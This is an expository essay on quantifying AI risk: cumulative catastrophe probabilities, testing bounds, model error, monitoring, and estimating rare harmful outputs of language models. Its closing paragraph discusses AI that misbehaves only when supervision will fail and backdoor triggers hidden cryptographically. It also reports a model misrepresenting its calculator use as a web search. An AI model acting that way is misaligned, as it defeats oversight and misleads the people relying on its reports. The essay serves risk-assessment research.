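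The same arithmetic applies to any system that needs repeated approval. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI system for a limited time, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. If each approval allows a 1% probability of permanent catastrophe, the cumulative probability reaches 63% after 100 approvals. If each allowance is instead 10% smaller than the last, the cumulative probability never reaches 10%.

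Limits on near-term risk and on total risk can recommend opposite actions. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, write the probability of surviving forever as

S∞ = exp(−∫ δₜ dt),

where δₜ is the hazard of human-made catastrophe at time t. They leave out natural catastrophes, for which they cite an estimated hazard below 1 in 870,000 per year. In their simplest model, the hazard depends only on the level of technology. Faster progress then shortens the time spent at each dangerous level, so it lowers the total risk if that total is finite and makes no difference if it is infinite.

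Imagine that the hazard is negligible for 50 years, then 0.1% per year for a century, then negligible again. The total risk is 9.5%. If technology advances twice as fast, the dangerous stage begins after 25 years and lasts 50, and the total falls to 4.9%. But the risk over the first 50 years rises from almost nothing to 2.5%. A regulator with a 50-year horizon would oppose the faster path, and one who cared only about the total would favour it.

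This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that progress on safety speeds up along with everything else. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the hazard is the product of a technology level and a factor (1 + t)⁻², which represents safety measures that improve independently of technology. The probability of surviving forever is e⁻², or about 0.14, if technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, but zero if it grows as (1 + t)^1.5.

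In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects to judging actions by total risk. He discusses Nick Bostrom's claim that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. Bostrom's scenario covers a billion years, or ten million centuries. The probability of surviving that long reaches a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) only if a constant risk per century is no more than about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad gives 1.6). Many people who worry about existential risk put this century's risk above 10%, so the seemingly tiny reduction would require cutting the risk in every century more than 50,000-fold. Thorstad adds that we can predictably affect the risk in our own century but hardly in distant ones, and concludes that we should focus on risk per century.

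The calculation assumes that the risk is the same in every century. If the risk is 10% this century and close to zero afterwards, a very small reduction now raises the chance of long-term survival by 10⁻⁸. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether the risk will fall. The two measures give the same ranking of actions that affect only this century, because the probability of long-term survival is the probability of surviving this century multiplied by a factor that those actions do not change. The measures differ on how much those actions are worth, and on actions that move risk between centuries, such as speeding up technological progress.

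The probability of long-run survival also depends on how uncertain we are about the yearly risk. *The discount rate is not zero* compares a known small yearly risk with a small chance of a larger one, using the speculation that our universe is a simulation that someone might shut down. Suppose we either know that the yearly risk is one in a million, or think there is a 1% chance that it is one in 10,000 and a 99% chance that it is zero. The probability of catastrophe in the first year is the same in both cases, but the probability of surviving ten million years is about 0.00005 in the first and 0.99 in the second.

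## What evidence can support each claim

The simplest evidence that a risk is small is a record without failures. Suppose a system has completed n independent trials and never failed. If it fails with probability p per trial, the chance of this record is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. The failure probability is therefore at most 3/n with 95% confidence, or 4.6/n with 99% confidence.

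A tester needs about three billion failure-free hours to support a claim of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. That is 342,000 years for one machine, or 34 years for 10,000 machines. Littlewood and Strigini took up this problem in 1993, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, because aviation had adopted limits of that size. A common estimate is that testing can support claims down to about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, and 10⁻⁵ already takes 34 machine-years.

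A system that only just meets its limit has a 5% chance of passing such a test. To have a 95% chance, it must be about 58 times safer than the limit requires.

The bound also applies only to the conditions of the test. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, separates tests that look for faults from tests that measure how often a system fails in use. Repairing many faults is weak evidence of a low failure rate, because many of those faults may rarely cause failures. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures per year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2.

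In Zhao's example of a properly stated claim, the operator of a customer-support model accepts a version only if, with 95% confidence, it fails seriously in fewer than 2.5% of billing disputes. Observing 119 independent conversations without a serious failure would be enough, provided they resemble real customers' conversations. The mix of tasks can greatly change the measured success rate. GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another, so a user with nine tasks of the first kind for each one of the second would get 87% correct answers, while a user with the opposite mix would get 59%.

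### Correlated steps and slow mixing

The 3/n bound fails when trials are not independent. Suppose a system alternates between calm periods that average a million steps and storms that average 10,000. It causes harm with probability 0.001 per step during storms and never otherwise, so its long-run harm rate is about 10⁻⁵. A million-step test that starts in calm conditions has a 37% chance of including no storm. The tester would then report a rate of at most 3 × 10⁻⁶, less than a third of the true rate. The chance of error is therefore at least 37%, not 5%, and reducing it requires a test that covers several storms.

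Zhao warns that 2,000 responses from a language model can contain far less information than 2,000 independent trials, because they share users, documents and earlier turns of conversation. If 100 users receive 20 responses each, and any two outcomes for the same user have a correlation of 0.5, the responses estimate the average about as precisely as 190 independent responses would.

In the extreme case, more steps do not help. A tester who watches one of the randomly installed servers for a century learns that server's outage rate but almost nothing about how many others have a bad setup, because each server counts as a single trial for that question.

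### Sampling and unbounded time

A finite sample can't directly show what happens over unbounded time, but it can be enough to check a claim about it if we already know which transitions are possible. *Statistically Model Checking PCTL Specifications on Markov Decision Processes via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Roohi et al., 2020) gives an algorithm that checks unbounded requirements this way. The algorithm tests a requirement and its negation at the same time, over longer and longer horizons, until there are enough samples to decide between them. It stops with probability one unless the true probability exactly equals the required threshold. To test whether a system stays safe forever, however, the algorithm must be given in advance the states where the system can remain safe indefinitely.

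The server whose operator retires some degraded machines is a simple case. If we know that a retired machine never comes back, we can follow each run until it ends in Retired or Harm, which takes 910 steps on average. About 900 runs are enough to estimate the 0.9 probability of lasting safety to within two percentage points. But the runs provide no evidence that retirement is permanent.

A tester who knows the system's structure can also run a shorter test. Every outage of the original server passes through Degraded, so the tester can start servers there deliberately and see a hundred outages in about 10,000 steps, compared with 910,000 steps of ordinary operation. Multiplying the probability that a fault leads to an outage by the frequency of faults, which is easy to measure, then gives the outage rate. If some outages bypass Degraded, this estimate will be too low.

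### How each claim responds to model error

Suppose a model has a closed safe set, but the real system leaves that set with probability 10⁻¹² per step, spends one step in a harmful state and then returns.

| Claim | According to the model | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of staying safe forever | 1 | 0 |
| Probability of harm within a million steps | 0 | 10⁻⁶ |
| Long-run harm rate | 0 | about 10⁻¹² |

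The first claim is completely wrong, while the other two are only negligibly wrong. Larger errors can also have moderate effects on a rate. If the original server goes from Degraded to Harm with probability 0.02 instead of 0.01, and returns to Normal correspondingly less often, its outage rate roughly doubles, from 1/9101 to 1/4551.

The equation for gain and bias gives a general bound. Let p be the model's transition probabilities, with gain g and bias h for some reward r. Let p̃ be the true probabilities, with stationary distribution π̃ and gain g̃, and assume that each chain has a single closed group. We average both sides of g + h(s) = r(s) + Σₜ p(s, t) · h(t) over π̃. Because a step of the true chain leaves π̃ unchanged, this simplifies to

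g̃ − g = Σₛ π̃(s) Σₜ (p̃(s, t) − p(s, t)) · h(t).

If the model puts at most a probability ε in the wrong place in each state, it follows that

|g̃ − g| ≤ ε · (max h − min h).

If the reward is 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere, this bounds the error in that state's stationary probability. For outages of the original server, h is 0 in Normal, 0.011 in Degraded and 0.9999 in Harm, so an error of ε changes the outage rate by less than ε. When the probability of going from Degraded to Harm doubles, the bound allows a change of 0.01, but the actual change is 0.00011 because the server is rarely in Degraded.

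The bound is much weaker for systems that recover slowly from the effects of an error, because even a small error can then change the rate substantially. In one version of the randomly installed servers, someone corrects a bad setup with probability 10⁻⁹ per step. A server that starts with a bad setup then has about 99,000 more outages in total than one that starts with a good setup, so the biases differ by that amount. An error of 10⁻⁹ could therefore change the outage rate by as much as 0.0001. For example, if good setups also turn bad with the same probability, every server spends half its time in each condition, and the rate rises more than fivefold, from 0.000011 to 0.00006.

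A controller can allow for this uncertainty by planning for the worst transition probabilities that the evidence permits. The average-reward optimality equation then becomes

g + h(s) = maxₐ minₚ [ r(s, a) + Σₜ p(t) · h(t) ],

where the minimum is over the permitted probabilities for state s and action a. This form requires a single closed group under every policy and every permitted model. Suppose the operator of the two-mode server knows only that a degraded server fails with probability at most 0.02 per step. To guarantee at most one outage per 20,000 steps, the server can run fast in only 14% of its Normal steps instead of 39%, and its average reward falls from 0.874 to 0.826.

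### Errors at every step

The bound (1 − ε)ⁿ from Dalrymple and colleagues, given in the first section, treats model error differently, as a chance ε of error at each step whatever happened before. The bound is the probability that the world model is right at all n steps, so it falls to zero as n grows. With ε = 10⁻⁹ and one step per second, it stays above 99% for 116 days.

The value of ε also needs evidence. If observers have compared the model with reality for N independent steps and found no error, the 3/n bound supports ε = 3/N. The guarantee over n steps is then about 1 − 3n/N, which is at least 99% only if n is at most N/300. A one-year guarantee at this level therefore requires 300 years of error-free observation, which a fleet can accumulate in parallel.

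A claim about the rate of harm seems to avoid this problem. Suppose the proven harm rate is r while the model is accurate, and each error causes at most k additional harms before the model becomes accurate again. The long-run harm rate is then at most r + kε, however long the system runs. With r = 0, k = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁹, the bound is one harm per billion steps.

This works only if errors do not persist. Suppose that at each step when the model is accurate, an error begins with probability 10⁻⁹ and then lasts for some time.

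| Average length of an error, at one step per second | Long-run share of time the model is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 step | 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 day | 0.00009 |
| 1 year | 0.03 |
| Forever | 1 |

The proof does not cover periods when the model is wrong, so in the last row it gives no bound on the long-run rate.

Many errors are of this last kind. A model with the wrong probability of going from Degraded to Harm is wrong at every step and always in the same direction. If a model has a 1% chance of containing a permanent mistake and is otherwise right at every step, then a proof of safety holds with probability 99% over any horizon, including an unbounded one, and the bound (1 − ε)ⁿ is far too low. The rate claim has the same 1% chance of being completely wrong, and running the system longer won't average the mistake away.

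### Changing environments

If the environment keeps changing, a long-run rate may not exist. Suppose good and bad periods alternate, each twice as long as the one before, and the harm rate is 10⁻⁴ in bad periods and zero in good ones. The running average then swings between about 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ and 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ forever. No stationary distribution describes this system, but an upper bound on the expected number of harms in each year would still make sense.

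Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers should assume such change will occur, because powerful AI is itself likely to create unprecedented situations. They use this to argue against relying on tests for long-term guarantees. Such change is equally a problem for a proof that relies on a fixed world model.

The usual reply is to certify the system for a limited period, monitor it and then certify it again. Zhao recommends specifying, for each claim, the version and conditions of use it covers and the changes that require a new assessment. For a language model, these include changes in its weights, instructions, filters, document sources and users. Light monitoring can continue between full assessments.

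Monitoring makes persistent errors temporary, as the rate claim requires. Its value depends on how quickly the operator notices a change. If the server's outage rate rises from 1/91,001 to 1/9,101, about three outages in quick succession are enough to raise the alarm, which takes about 27,000 steps. But if each machine in a fleet of 10,000 has a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour and that rate rises tenfold, the operator should expect only 0.9 failures across the fleet in the following year, too few to reveal the change.

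An operator can instead watch for warning signs that are more common than harm. If the first harm is permanent, the alarm has to come before it. The original server has 90 faults for every outage, so a change in the fault rate shows up much sooner. But counting faults would miss a change in how often the technician repairs them successfully, which affects the outage rate but not the number of faults.

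### Rare outputs of language models

Language models answer billions of queries a day, so even very rare failures can matter. Direct testing is again limited by the 3/n bound. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), some models made no mistakes on a set of school mathematics problems in an evaluation of size one million. The paper still gives an upper bound of 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ on their failure probability, at a confidence level above 95%.

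Importance sampling can reach lower probabilities. The tester draws inputs x from a distribution q that makes the rare output more common, and corrects for this by weighting each result:

Pr(rare output) = E_q[ (p(x)/q(x)) · 1{rare output} ],

where p is the original distribution and the last factor is 1 if the rare output occurs and 0 otherwise.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this approach on three small transformers with one, two and four layers. The rare event was that a particular token (a word or part of a word) became the model's top prediction. They drew inputs from eight distributions, with each token drawn independently. For each model and distribution, they ran about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities and picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could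 use only 65,536 model calls, so ordinary sampling would usually not produce the target even once.

Both of Wu and Hilton's importance-sampling methods beat the alternatives. The one that adjusts each input token separately did better on smaller models, and the one that takes combinations of tokens into account did better on larger ones. A third method splits the model's internal activations into two uncorrelated parts, treats them as independent, and recombines parts from different inputs to produce billions of synthetic samples, without searching for inputs that cause the rare output. It was less accurate, but they remain interested in this type of method because a search can fail. For example, if a model computes a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the hash as random makes it easy to estimate how often that output occurs.

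Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that Wu and Hilton's comparison adjusts each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a real tester would not have. Their method writes the probability of a rare event as a product of larger conditional probabilities, much as the tester above divided an outage into a fault and what follows it. It does better than the recombination method on the one- and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates matter about equally. When underestimates matter far more, the recombination method can do better because it tends to overestimate. That bias is useful in a safety assessment, but it doesn't make the estimate a sound upper bound.

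These experiments concern single tokens and artificial inputs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied whole responses to 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response. They then altered the model's internal activations to make harmful responses more common, and used importance sampling to estimate the original probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Harmless-looking changes in wording could shift these probabilities by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 10⁻⁷ to 0.28. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore poor evidence about how likely a harmful response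 is when another user words the same request differently.

### From small tests to deployment

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the riskiest queries in a small test. They first estimate the probability p that each query produces the unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score ψ = −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the share S(ψ) of queries that score above ψ roughly follows

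log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n then gives a forecast of the highest score among n queries.

The main experiments used two Claude models and their base versions, with up to 100,000 generated queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% of the forecasts were that close and 34% were too low. The method is much better than assuming that nothing worse than the test results will happen, but a factor of ten is a large error for a safety limit.

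The fitted line also implies that the forecast highest probability tends to one as n grows without limit, so some query would eventually produce the behaviour almost every time. Nobody has tested the line that far. The deployments in the experiments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests, and their queries came from the same distribution as the test queries.

That distribution is part of the claim. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often 12 models produce extremely long responses, and how often ten of those models produce extremely repetitive ones. They used a separate language model to define a distribution of random prompts, and the estimates varied substantially when they changed that distribution, so they present their figures as a way to compare models, not as forecasts of what users will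 see.

The most direct check so far is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), which took conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next response, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The team fixed its predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the actual rates. Across 60 predictions for three models, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, it was no more accurate overall than assuming every rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

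The worst prediction was too low by a factor of 21. The method predicted that the model would use the web browser as a calculator and misrepresent this as a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real service. Changes in what users asked mattered less, although misbehaviour rates often varied as much within one model's deployment as between one model and the next.

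Even a perfect simulation of this kind can miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a simulation of a million conversations will probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million. The chance of seeing it at all is under 10%.

Random sampling is weakest against deliberate failures. *Probabilistic Methods*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, warns that a system trying to escape human control might misbehave only in the rare cases where supervision will fail. Dalrymple and colleagues cite research showing that an attacker can hide a trigger in a model so that finding the trigger is cryptographically hard. The trigger could have practically zero probability under any distribution a tester might choose, but its probability in use depends on when the attacker decides to send it.
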